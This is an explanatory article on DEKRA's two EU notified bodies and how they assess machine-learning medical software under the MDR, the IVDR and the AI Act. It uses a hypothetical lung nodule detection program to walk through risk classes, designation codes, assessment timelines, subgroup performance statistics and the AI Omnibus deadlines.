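# DEKRA as a medical device notified body assessing AI-based software

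## Notified bodies and DEKRA's designations

DEKRA is a German testing and certification group. Two of its companies are notified bodies for medical devices: an EU member state has designated each to assess whether devices meet EU law before they go on sale. The German company, DEKRA Certification GmbH (DEKRA GmbH), has the number 0124, and the Dutch company, DEKRA Certification B.V. (DEKRA B.V.), has the number 0344. Both belong to Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, according to its *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026). Notified bodies assess medical software that uses machine learning under the same device laws as infusion pumps and pacemakers.

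### CE marking and the three laws

A medical device generally needs a CE mark before it can be sold in the EU. The mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets the applicable EU rules. For most low-risk devices, the manufacturer makes this declaration alone, but for all others it first needs a certificate from a notified body. DEKRA's *Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* page lists the classes that need a certificate: III, IIb and IIa, in descending order of risk, plus class I devices that are sterile, reusable or have a measuring function.

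Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the MDR, has governed medical devices since 26 May 2021, when it replaced two older directives. The European Commission (2025) says medical devices can include software as well as instruments, appliances and implants, so a program can qualify with no hardware attached.

Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body, such as blood or tissue. It has applied since 26 May 2022 and sorts devices by risk into classes A (lowest) to D (highest). Notified bodies assess classes B, C and D, and the sterile products in class A. AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details*, an analysis of notified body designations, quotes a Dutch public health estimate that about 7% of in vitro diagnostics needed a notified body under the old directive and 84% need one now.

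The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI systems across industries and places its main product requirements on high-risk systems. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that notified bodies help assess these systems and that member states must set up procedures to designate those bodies. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

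### What a notified body does and who supervises it

According to the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate, a notified body examines the technical documentation, which is the manufacturer's file on a device's design, risks, testing and clinical evidence. It also audits the manufacturer, sometimes without warning, and visits the most important subcontractors. If the device and the manufacturer meet the legal requirements, the body issues a certificate that is valid in every EU country. A software company anywhere in the EU can therefore go to either DEKRA B.V. in the Netherlands or DEKRA GmbH in Germany.

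An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority of its own country. In Germany that authority is the ZLG, a joint office of the federal states, which designates and monitors the bodies, according to the *Notified Bodies* page of BfArM, the federal agency for medicines and medical devices. In the Netherlands the health minister designates them and the Inspectorate monitors them. In both countries, a joint team of national officials, Commission assessors and experts from other member states examines the applicant and audits it on site, and the applicant must correct any faults the team finds. The Commission and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, also give their opinions before the designation. Some designations have taken more than two years, according to AgencyIQ.

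The Inspectorate continues to supervise the Dutch bodies afterwards. It visits them, reads their certification files, observes their audits at manufacturers' premises and investigates reports about their methods or decisions. Each body undergoes a full re-assessment every five years. Authorities in two different countries supervise DEKRA's two companies under the same EU rules.

The manufacturer pays DEKRA for the assessment. Under DEKRA's process, the manufacturer first describes its organisation and product, then receives a quotation with estimated costs, audit duration and timelines. It accepts the quotation before filing the formal application. DEKRA's *Notified bodies* page also offers a price list for MDR and IVDR work. DEKRA says an MDR certificate usually takes 12 to 18 months. The certificate lasts five years, with surveillance audits every year.

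This arrangement has a weakness, since a notified body earns its income from the companies it judges, and those companies can take their business elsewhere. EU law therefore requires notified bodies to be independent and impartial. In DEKRA's *Declaration of Commitment*, the top management of DEKRA GmbH's notified body pledges that the pay of managers and assessors will not depend on the results of assessments. This removes a personal incentive to pass a device, but the company still has an interest in keeping its clients. The main check on that interest is outside supervision by the ZLG or the Inspectorate. Prices and timelines also differ between notified bodies. DEKRA (2026) told its customers about a draft Commission regulation that would address both, on which consultation closed on 23 January 2026.

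### DEKRA's designations from 2019 to 2025

Organisations could apply for designation under the two regulations from 26 November 2017, but the first approvals came only in 2019. *EC Designates Third Notified Body Under MDR* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the Commission announced DEKRA GmbH as the third notified body under the MDR on 14 August 2019, after BSI UK and TÜV SÜD. DEKRA gives the date as 15 August. The dates are consistent because a designation becomes valid the day after the Commission publishes it in NANDO, its database of notified bodies, as ZLG's *Notified Bodies under Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* explains.

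On 10 October 2019, DEKRA GmbH became the first notified body designated under the IVDR. *EC Unveils First Notified Body Designation Under IVDR* (Brennan, 2019) reports that only 11 organisations had by then submitted complete IVDR applications, against 40 for the MDR, and that experts feared a shortage. *Number 8* (Brennan, 2019) reports that DEKRA B.V. became the eighth MDR notified body, and the third in the Netherlands, on 16 December 2019. DEKRA (2021) announced DEKRA B.V.'s IVDR designation on 16 June 2021.

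The two MDR designations differ in one respect that matters for software, which is their coverage of active implantable devices, such as pacemakers. DEKRA GmbH's designation excludes these but covers other active devices and non-active devices, according to DEKRA's *Certification according to MDR (EU) 2017/745* page. DEKRA B.V.'s designation includes some types of active implantable device.

DEKRA had two notified bodies under each regulation for nearly four years, until DEKRA GmbH relinquished its IVDR designation on 1 April 2025 and DEKRA B.V. took over the work. DEKRA calls this a strategic decision on its *In-vitro-Diagnostic Medical Device Regulation (IVDR)* page and attributes it to the IVDR's extensive requirements for notified bodies and the longer transition periods for manufacturers. It expected the move to streamline its operations, strengthen its IVDR expertise and help it serve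 a varied customer base.

The grounds are plausible. Each designation brings its own monitoring and five-yearly re-assessment, so a group with two IVDR bodies does much of the same work twice. The transition periods also affect demand. According to DEKRA's *IVDR notified body* page, a July 2024 amendment lets manufacturers keep selling many tests with old certificates until 31 December 2027. This gives them less reason to hurry. Both companies' MDR designations did not change. DEKRA's *Notified Bodies* overview is out of date and still lists both companies under the IVDR.

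### How codes limit a designation

A designation under the MDR or IVDR covers particular types of device. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/2185* (2017) lists the codes for these types. An applicant names the codes it wants, and the national authority grants those for which it finds the applicant competent. The notified body may assess only devices covered by the codes it was granted.

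The MDR list has four families. MDA codes describe active devices, roughly those that need a power source, and software counts among them. MDN codes describe non-active devices such as bone screws. MDS codes mark special characteristics, for instance sterility, and MDT codes mark manufacturing technologies. The IVDR has a parallel list. Across both, four codes deal with software directly:

- MDA 0315: software, under the MDR
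- MDS 1009: devices that incorporate or use software, or that software controls, under the MDR
- IVS 1009: software that is an in vitro diagnostic device in itself, under the IVDR
- IVS 1010: in vitro diagnostic devices that incorporate or use software, or that software controls

None of these codes is specific to AI. A simple dose calculator and a neural network that reads X-rays can both fall under MDA 0315, so a manufacturer cannot judge a notified body's experience with machine learning from the code alone. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, proposes using the existing software codes to cover the requirements of the AI Act as well.

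MDCG's *Explanatory note on MDR codes* (2019), which is not legally binding, explains how to apply the codes. Every device gets exactly one MDA or MDN code. If several fit, the one highest in the list applies, because the codes that demand the most specialised technical knowledge are at the top. Stand-alone software is an exception and gets MDA 0315 even if other codes fit, because assessing it requires very specific knowledge. The notified body then adds every MDS code that applies and at least one MDT code.

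An authority can also attach a condition to a code when a body's staff cannot cover everything within it. The MDCG wants these conditions to be unambiguous. For example, "Condition: heart valves" is unacceptable because it could mean that the body may assess only heart valves or everything except them. The official notification lists each code on its own line with the permitted procedures and any conditions, as in the *Notification of a Body in the framework of a technical harmonization directive* (2024) for TÜV NORD, another German body.

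The best published count of DEKRA's designation codes is AgencyIQ's, made in June 2024 from the NANDO certificates of all 49 MDR bodies. Both DEKRA companies held at least 60 of the 71 MDR codes. AgencyIQ did not publish each body's full list, but 48 of the 49 bodies held MDA 0315, so at least one DEKRA company must have held it, and with designations this broad both very probably did. MDS 1009 was held by 47 bodies. One of the two without it was Scarlet, a small Dutch body that assesses only software and holds four codes, so at most one DEKRA company can have lacked it. The count does not show whether either company's software codes carry conditions, so a manufacturer would have to check the current NANDO entry. For the IVDR, AgencyIQ gives no figures by code and says only that designations generally cover most codes.

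### An example

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to find signs of bleeding in head CT scans and sells it as a program that runs on a hospital's computers. The company applies to DEKRA GmbH and proposes codes for the product. DEKRA GmbH checks the codes when it reviews the application, before it signs a contract, and makes the final decision on which ones apply. The program goes under MDA 0315 because it is stand-alone software, even though the code for a CT scanner, MDA 0201 (imaging devices that use ionising radiation), is higher in the list.

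DEKRA GmbH may accept the application if it holds MDA 0315 without conditions, along with the MDS and MDT codes the product needs. If the ZLG had limited MDA 0315 to, say, radiotherapy planning software, DEKRA would have to refuse a product outside that limit. The review must also establish that DEKRA has suitable staff available. The MDCG warns that the codes may be very broad, so a reviewer authorised for MDA 0315 may still lack the knowledge a particular product requires.

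The answer depends on the form of the product, even when the machine-learning technique is the same. The last column below is based on each company's published scope and on the assumption that the company holds the codes shown.

| Product | Law | Main codes | DEKRA company that could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone program that reads CT scans | MDR | MDA 0315 | DEKRA GmbH or DEKRA B.V. |
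| CT scanner with the same program built in | MDR | MDA 0201, MDS 1009 | DEKRA GmbH or DEKRA B.V. |
| Implanted defibrillator that uses a learned model to detect dangerous heart rhythms | MDR | MDA 0101, MDS 1009 | DEKRA B.V. only |
| Stand-alone program that looks for cancer in images of tissue samples | IVDR | IVR 0301, IVS 1009 | DEKRA B.V. only, since April 2025 |

### Designation and accreditation

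An organisation becomes a notified body only through designation, which is a public authority's decision that it may assess specific types of product under a specific law. Accreditation is a finding by a national accreditation body that an organisation is competent for a certain task, such as running a test laboratory or certifying management systems. Companies in this field often advertise designations and accreditations side by side, and the two are easy to confuse.

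DEKRA GmbH issues certificates under the MDR as notified body 0124. It is also an accredited certification body that certifies manufacturers' quality management systems (their documented processes for designing, making and monitoring products) against the standard EN ISO 13485. DEKRA describes the two roles separately. A software company with only an ISO 13485 certificate from DEKRA still needs an MDR certificate to put a CE mark on a class IIa device.

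A device with electrical parts or a wireless connection needs safety tests. DEKRA says its notified body accepts results from DEKRA Product Testing or any other accredited laboratory. The laboratory's accreditation makes its measurements acceptable as evidence, but the notified body decides on the certificate. Likewise, DEKRA's accreditation for biometric systems does not by itself make it a notified body under the AI Act.

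The United Kingdom has its own device law. The government document *DEKRA Active Implantable Medical Devices Scope May25* (2025) lists DEKRA Certification UK Ltd as approved body 8505 and records its accreditation by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

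## How machine-learning medical software is assessed under the MDR and IVDR

A hypothetical program that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans illustrates the assessment. Nodules are small spots in the lung, most of them harmless and a few of them early cancers. A radiologist decides what to do about the spots the program marks. The manufacturer trained a neural network on scans in which radiologists had marked the nodules, then froze the model, so the version on sale does not learn from new patients. The manufacturer applies to DEKRA GmbH for an MDR certificate. DEKRA has published little about how it assesses AI, but the law and the notified bodies' associations describe the process in detail.

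### The risk class

Rule 11 of the MDR sorts software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on its output. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs and a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects most AI-based devices to fall in class IIa or higher, so most would need a notified body.

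The manufacturer of the nodule program proposes class IIb, because a false alarm can lead to an operation and a missed nodule can delay cancer treatment. A reviewer might argue for class III, since a missed cancer can be fatal. The manufacturer could answer that the radiologist also reads the whole scan, so a miss by the program rarely decides the outcome. Rule 11 can support either classification. If they cannot agree, the national authority decides.

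Under the IVDR, a test's class depends on what a wrong result could do to the patient and to other people. Software that looks for cancer in images of tissue samples is in class C, along with other cancer tests. Class D includes tests that screen donated blood for HIV, where one error can lead to someone else being infected. The assessment steps are much the same as under the MDR.

### From quotation to contract

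Team-NB's *MDR Certification Process (including Pre-application, Application and Post Application phases)* (2026) describes the steps its members have agreed on, although each notified body may ask for more information. Before DEKRA GmbH quotes a price, it must check that the product is a medical device and that the proposed class is right. The manufacturer sends a description of the program, its intended purpose and its proposed designation codes, and details of the manufacturer's sites, staff and main suppliers. The manufacturer must also disclose earlier applications to other notified bodies, including those that did not lead to a certificate.

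After the manufacturer accepts the quotation and applies, DEKRA checks that its own designation codes and staff cover the device, that the file is complete, and that the chosen procedure suits the device. If DEKRA accepts the application, it signs a contract with the manufacturer. If DEKRA refuses the application, or the manufacturer withdraws it, DEKRA records this in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, which makes a refusal harder to hide from the next notified body the manufacturer approaches.

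### The audit and the review of the documents

Auditors visit the manufacturer to examine its quality management system. For a company that makes only software, they would look mainly at how it collects data, trains and releases models, and handles complaints. If the manufacturer paid another firm to label its scans, the auditors may visit that firm too. The manufacturer must correct any major fault, and the notified body must verify the correction, before the auditors can recommend a certificate.

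Other reviewers read the technical documentation. The notified body must read the file for every class III device and most implantable class IIb devices, but it only samples the files of other class IIb and class IIa devices. The nodule company has a single product, so sampling does not reduce its review. DEKRA might issue a certificate to a company with twenty imaging programs after reading only some of the files, then read others in the following years.

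The reviewers can include a software expert, a clinician and a statistician. They write one report on the technical documentation and another on the clinical evidence. MDCG guidance divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. For the nodule program, the manufacturer must show that nodules are a meaningful sign of lung cancer, that the program reliably finds them in CT files, and that radiologists who use it get clinically useful results. Published research can cover the first part, but the other two usually need data on the program itself. The manufacturer must also say whether it needs a clinical study or can justify not doing one.

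### What reviewers ask about a learned model

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (Team-NB and IG-NB, 2024) contains the notified bodies' own list of questions. IG-NB is an alliance of German notified bodies. Version 1.1, from December 2024, was still active on 30 June 2026, according to Team-NB's list of position papers (2026). Both DEKRA companies belong to Team-NB. The German parliament's lobby register entry, *Interessengemeinschaft der Benannten Stellen für Medizinprodukte in Deutschland (IG-NB)* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), gives the number of IG-NB members as ten but does not name them, so it does not show whether DEKRA GmbH is one.

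The questionnaire is not mandatory and has no pass marks. Its questions are about the manufacturer's processes, and whether a given accuracy is good enough still has to be judged for each device. Many questions refer to a clause of the MDR or to a standard, but five of the eight on labelling refer to neither. A manufacturer should still expect to answer those five because, as Team-NB points out, notified bodies must take best-practice documents into account even when the manufacturer does not claim to follow them.

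Reviewers ask where the scans came from, how many there are and why they represent the patients the product will be used on. Scans from one university hospital might come from sicker patients and newer machines than those in an ordinary clinic. Reviewers also ask who labelled the scans, how the manufacturer trained those people and how it checked their work. These checks matter for nodules because radiologists often disagree about small ones. If three radiologists read each scan, the manufacturer needs a rule for cases where only one marked a nodule.

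Developers use training data to adjust the model, validation data to choose between versions of it, and test data to measure the final version. Reviewers ask how the manufacturer kept the test data out of the first two stages. A common mistake is to divide the data by scan. If a patient had two scans, one could end up in the training data and the other in the test data, and testing the model on a nodule it was trained on would inflate its score. Dividing the data by patient prevents this.

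To address robustness, the manufacturer must specify what the program does with a scan it cannot handle, such as one with the wrong slice thickness or an image of the abdomen. Reviewers also ask about overfitting, where a model has learned patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere, and about deliberate attacks, such as small changes to an image that make the model miss a nodule. The manufacturer should explain why it did not choose a simpler model that is easier to interpret.

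When reviewers assess the user interface, they ask whether users understand the results, and whether they check them or trust them blindly. A radiologist who stops searching once the program has marked two nodules may miss a third. The radiologist and the program together can then perform worse than the program's own test results suggest, so the manufacturer has to test the program with real users.

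The manufacturer must plan how it will monitor whether patients or scanners in hospitals start to differ from those in its data, and set the thresholds at which it will act. It should also check whether the reference standard is still current. If radiologists changed their definition of a suspicious nodule, for example, the old labels would be out of date.

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, covers similar stages, from planning and data collection to product withdrawal.

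### 92% overall, 80% on one scanner

Suppose the test data contain 200 nodules and the program finds 184 of them, or 92%. Since 200 nodules are only a sample, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87 to 95%. If the manufacturer had promised a rate of at least 85%, the program would seem to meet it.

The questionnaire also has a question about results for separate features of the data. Of the 200 nodules, 30 are in images from one type of scanner, and the program finds 24 of those, or 80%. In images from the other scanners, it finds 160 of 170, or 94%.

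| Scans | Nodules found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scanners | 184 of 200 | 92% | about 87 to 95% |
| One scanner type | 24 of 30 | 80% | about 63 to 90% |
| All other scanners | 160 of 170 | 94% | about 90 to 97% |

The problem barely shows in the overall figure because the weak scanner type supplied only 15% of the nodules. In a hospital that owns only that type, the program might miss one nodule in five. The evidence for this is limited because the interval for that scanner type is wide, and a manufacturer that checks twenty subgroups will probably find a poor result somewhere by chance. The intervals also assume that each nodule is independent, which is not quite true when several come from one patient. A reviewer could reasonably ask for more scans. With 300 nodules from that scanner type and the same 80% rate, the interval would narrow to about 75 to 84%, and the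 manufacturer could no longer attribute the poor result to chance.

The manufacturer could also exclude the scanner type in the instructions for use, or retrain the model with more scans from it. If the manufacturer retrains because of these results, it has used the test data to guide development, so it needs new test data to measure the new version fairly.

None of these figures measure false alarms. A program that marked every spot in every lung would find all 200 nodules but be useless, so the reviewer also needs the number of false marks per scan.

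### Decision and surveillance

After the audit and the document review, notified body staff who took no part in them check the reports for unresolved faults and decide whether the manufacturer's monitoring plan is adequate. The notified body then issues or refuses the certificate. It can attach conditions or make the certificate valid for less than the five-year maximum. For the nodule program, it might set a date for reviewing new results from the weak scanner type.

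The notified body carries out surveillance audits every year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The manufacturer must send the notified body copies of its serious incident reports. If several hospitals reported that the software had missed cancers, DEKRA could hold an extra audit or bring forward its next review of the technical documentation. Taylor (2026) reported in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that the Commission has proposed replacing the five-year limit with periodic reviews that depend on risk.

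### Time limits from February 2027

DEKRA estimates that an MDR certificate takes 12 to 18 months. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*, which the European Commission adopted on 4 May 2026, will soon limit how long each step may take. The limits do not cover assessments for which the notified body and the manufacturer signed a contract before 25 February 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

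| Step | Maximum | Permitted interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Application review and contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Audit of the quality management system | 120 days | 4, plus 2 for each additional site audited |
| Review of the technical documentation | 90 days | 4 |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 1 |

The audit and the document review run in parallel under the usual procedure, so only the longer one counts towards the total. That gives 30 + 120 + 20 = 170 days. If DEKRA GmbH received a complete application for the nodule program on 1 March 2027 and nothing interrupted the work, it would have to issue or refuse the certificate by 18 August.

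In practice, the assessment will often pause, because the notified body may stop the clock while the manufacturer answers questions or corrects faults. The regulation limits the number of interruptions but not their length, which the notified body and the manufacturer agree on. If the audit stopped three times for 60 days each, the whole process would take 350 days and still be within the limits. The notified body must continue even after missing a deadline, because a missed deadline is not sufficient reason to refuse a certificate.

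The regulation also makes prices easier to compare. A quotation must list separate costs for the audit and the document review, typical surveillance costs, and an estimate of any extra costs. The notified body must warn the manufacturer before costs rise by more than 10%. From 2028, each notified body must publish a yearly report on its timelines and its median total cost.

DEKRA's *EU Draft Regulation on Annex VII* (2026), written while the rules were still a draft, lists questions about them without taking a position. These include whether fixed limits are achievable for complex or innovative devices, and whether readers would misinterpret the published figures without knowing how difficult each notified body's cases were. Both questions could matter for AI. For example, a notified body that accepts many unusual AI products may look slow and expensive beside one that mostly certifies simple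 devices.

### Changes after certification

If the manufacturer retrains the model to fix its weakness on one scanner type, the new version may find more nodules on that scanner but fewer on others, so the old test results no longer apply to the product.

The changes a manufacturer must report depend on its certificate. Class III devices and most implantable class IIb devices have a certificate for their technical documentation, and the notified body must approve any change to these devices that could affect safety or performance. The nodule program comes under a certificate for the quality management system, so the manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to the system or to the range of devices it covers. Whether a retrained model counts as a substantial change is partly a matter of judgement, and a careful manufacturer would agree on the criteria with DEKRA beforehand.

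Regulation 2026/977 allows 30 days to review a reported change, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to update the certificate. The total is 140 days, excluding interruptions, so a manufacturer retraining its model every three months could have a new version ready before DEKRA finished processing the previous one.

A program that kept learning in each hospital would be even harder to certify. The manufacturer tests one version, but after a few months every hospital would have a different one. The MDR also requires software to give repeatable results. If that means the same output for the same input every time, Hogan Lovells consider it unattainable for a learning system. Team-NB and IG-NB state that notified bodies do not currently regard such devices as "certifiable" unless the manufacturer keeps them operating safely within the range it has validated. For example, the manufacturer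 could let the program adjust its alarm threshold only between two values, and test that whole range in advance.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act is more flexible. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the manufacturer defined at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The manufacturer of the nodule program might plan to retrain the same network every year and release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of nodules overall and 85% on every common scanner type, with no more false alarms than before. Estimating whether a nodule is cancerous would be a new function and would probably need a new assessment.

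The MDR has no such exception. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025), joint guidance with the EU's AI Board, recommends applying the same exception under the MDR, but this is not legally binding. The law firm Hogan Lovells doubts that all notified bodies will follow it, because a body that skipped a review could later face claims that the MDR had required one. DEKRA GmbH could therefore insist on reviewing each yearly update, even if the manufacturer had planned them all in advance. The EU had also not explained, when the firm wrote, what a plan for future changes must contain, so the firm recommends using the IMDRF's guidance for now.

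### DEKRA's AI services and its impartiality

DEKRA also sells services to companies that develop medical AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Services for Medical Devices* page lists public training courses, including some on the AI Act, and testing of performance and of AI risks. It also lists assessments against international standards, such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and ISO/IEC TS 4213 on measuring how well a model classifies. The notified bodies' questionnaire refers to both, so the results could help a manufacturer answer it. An older copy of the page puts the two testing items under the heading "Trainings", so it is unclear whether DEKRA tests the models or teaches clients to test them. The page does not describe how DEKRA's notified bodies assess AI.

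These services could conflict with DEKRA's role as a notified body. Under Annex VII of the MDR, a notified body may not advise a manufacturer on the design, construction, marketing or maintenance of a device it assesses, and it may not have links to an organisation that gives such advice. It may provide general training on the rules and standards that is not specific to one client. DEKRA states on its *Notified and accredited bodies* page that it does not advise on the technical implementation of standards or directives.

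A public course on the AI Act is clearly acceptable. A DEKRA laboratory could also measure how many nodules a program finds, and the notified body could use the result as evidence. But if the laboratory told the manufacturer how to retrain the model, and DEKRA GmbH assessed the new version, DEKRA would in effect be judging its own advice. Notified bodies can explain what a requirement means, and Regulation 2026/977 encourages such discussions before a manufacturer applies.

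DEKRA's AI services page does not name any AI device that its notified bodies have certified. The number next to a product's CE mark shows whether either DEKRA company was involved.

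## What the AI Act adds and whether DEKRA may assess it

Because the lung nodule program needs a notified body's certificate under the MDR, it also falls under the AI Act's main product requirements, which apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. DEKRA usually takes 12 to 18 months, so a manufacturer planning to launch a product that month would have to apply in 2027.

### The high-risk test

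Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, medical AI is a high-risk AI system if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess that device. The table shows the result for each device class, according to the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the MDCG's joint guidance with the AI Board.

| Law | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| MDR | Classes IIa, IIb and III, and class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments | Other class I devices |
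| IVDR | Classes B, C and D, and sterile class A devices | Other class A devices |
| Both | | Devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house |

The nodule program is high-risk under the AI Act whether it ends up in MDR class IIa, IIb or III. High-risk status does not raise a device's MDR class.

Because the test depends on the assessment procedure, it can treat equally dangerous programs differently. A hospital that trained its own nodule program and used it only on its own patients would not need a notified body if it met the MDR's conditions for in-house devices. The program would therefore not be high-risk, although it could miss the same cancers as one that a notified body must assess. The MDCG (2025) acknowledges that in-house AI carries risks and plans further guidance on it.

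The term "safety component" matters for AI built into equipment. The European Union's AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarified that AI serving only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. In a CT scanner, a function that limits the radiation dose would count, while one that only suggests the order of appointments probably would not. The clarification does not help the manufacturer of the nodule program, because the program is itself a device.

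### What is new compared with the MDR

According to the MDCG, the MDR and IVDR cover the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The table summarises the MDCG's comparison.

| AI Act article | What the MDR already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuous process throughout the device's life | Risks to fundamental rights, and tests against measures and thresholds set in advance |
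| 10, data | Robust clinical data that represent the patients | Quality rules for the training, validation and test data |
| 11, technical documentation | Software design, data processing and risk management | Data governance, in the same file |
| 12, logging | Tracing of devices through the supply chain | Automatic records of how the system operates |
| 13, information for users | Purpose, operation and limitations | Enough explanation to interpret the output correctly |
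| 14, human oversight | Safe design and usability | A duty to design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reliable performance and protection against unauthorised access | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
| 17, quality management | A documented quality management system | Procedures for data, record-keeping and oversight |

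The MDR's data requirements mainly concern evidence that the finished device works. Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the training data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The manufacturer must look for biases that could harm patients or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. If 70% of the training scans for the nodule program came from men, the manufacturer would need evidence under the MDR that the program works for women. The AI Act would also require it to document how it examined the imbalance and what it did about it.

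Checking for bias may require information about patients' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law specially protects. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits the use of such data in exceptional cases if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The manufacturer must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

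The notified bodies' AI questionnaire already covers much of this, but it is voluntary, while Article 10 will be law.

Logging is a clearer addition. The MDR makes it possible to trace which hospital received a device, but Article 12 of the AI Act requires the device to record events automatically while it runs. For example, the nodule program might mark an average of two spots per scan for months, then only one after a hospital updates its scanner. A log of software versions, scanner settings and numbers of marks would help the manufacturer find the date and likely cause of the change. Without a log, the manufacturer might learn of the problem only when a hospital reported missed cancers.

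Human oversight under Article 14 must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The system must respond to its human operator and have built-in limits that it cannot override. The nodule program already leaves the decision to a radiologist. Its manufacturer could also display the original scan beside the marks, let the radiologist remove a mark, and warn the radiologist when a scan is outside the range the program can handle. Human control can also create risk, and the MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical system should not let someone interrupt a critical step if that would leave the patient at risk.

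The Act also extends monitoring after sale by requiring the manufacturer, where relevant, to check how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a hospital might use a second program that ranks scans by urgency based on the nodule marks. If the first program missed a nodule, the second could put that scan at the back of the queue, and the radiologist would see it later than if the hospital had used neither program.

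### One file, one quality system, one assessment

Manufacturers can meet the requirements of the AI Act and the MDR with the same paperwork. Article 8(2) of the Act lets them include its testing, reporting and documentation in the procedures and files they already keep under the MDR, and Article 11(2) provides for a single set of technical documentation. Article 17(3) lets them add the Act's quality management requirements to their existing system. Under Article 43(3), the notified body assesses both sets of requirements within the MDR procedure.

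For the nodule program, DEKRA GmbH would still carry out one audit and one document review. The auditors would also examine how the company manages data and records. The reviewers would also assess the search for bias and the design of the log, which would be in the same file as the clinical evidence. Annex VII of the AI Act gives a notified body full access to the training, validation and test data when its work requires it, so DEKRA could examine the scans and labels directly.

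The MDCG says the MDR's sampling rules also apply to the AI requirements, so some class IIa and IIb programs could go on sale before a notified body has read their AI documentation.

The Omnibus lets smaller companies provide the AI Act's technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. It also lets AI systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but this does not help device manufacturers because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

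### Dates and exemptions under the AI Omnibus

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *MDCG 2025-6* was published before this change and still gives the old date.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
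| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties may be limited |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities to comply |

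Under Article 2(13), the Commission may limit a duty in Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25 where it overlaps with a product law, such as the MDR, that gives equal or better protection, provided this does not weaken the AI Act's overall protection. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three, so even rules sent to them on the last day could take effect by early February 2028. The Commission could plausibly limit the duties on risk management and instructions for use, since the MDR already covers much of both. It is less likely to limit the logging duty because the MDR has no close equivalent. Until the Commission decides, manufacturers have to prepare for all the requirements.

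Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market before 2 August 2028, unless their design changes significantly on or after that date. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a type of product or only the individual units already sold. In 2025 the MDCG took the narrower view that each unit counts separately. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, however, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Recitals, which form part of a law's introduction, do not bind in the way articles do, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles. Recital 39 is also more recent than the MDCG's non-binding guidance, so manufacturers have good reason to rely on the recital.

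If the manufacturer first sold the nodule program in May 2028, it could keep selling the same version in 2029 without an AI Act assessment. Retraining the model that year to fix its weakness on one scanner type might count as a significant change and end the exemption. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch before August 2028 and then put off improvements, although the MDR still requires them to deal with safety problems.

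The exemption is also temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Article 111(2) does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, so a manufacturer that sells mainly to public hospitals cannot safely assume that the exemption will last.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, although a separate proposal would move them too.

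### Whether DEKRA may assess high-risk AI

Article 43(3), as amended, lets notified bodies under the MDR and IVDR assess high-risk AI systems before being designated under the AI Act. This could include both DEKRA companies, but only if the authority has already checked, as part of their device designation, that they meet four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act. These paragraphs require a body to be independent of the manufacturer, take no part in designing or advising on the systems it assesses, be professionally competent, and have enough staff who understand AI systems and their data.

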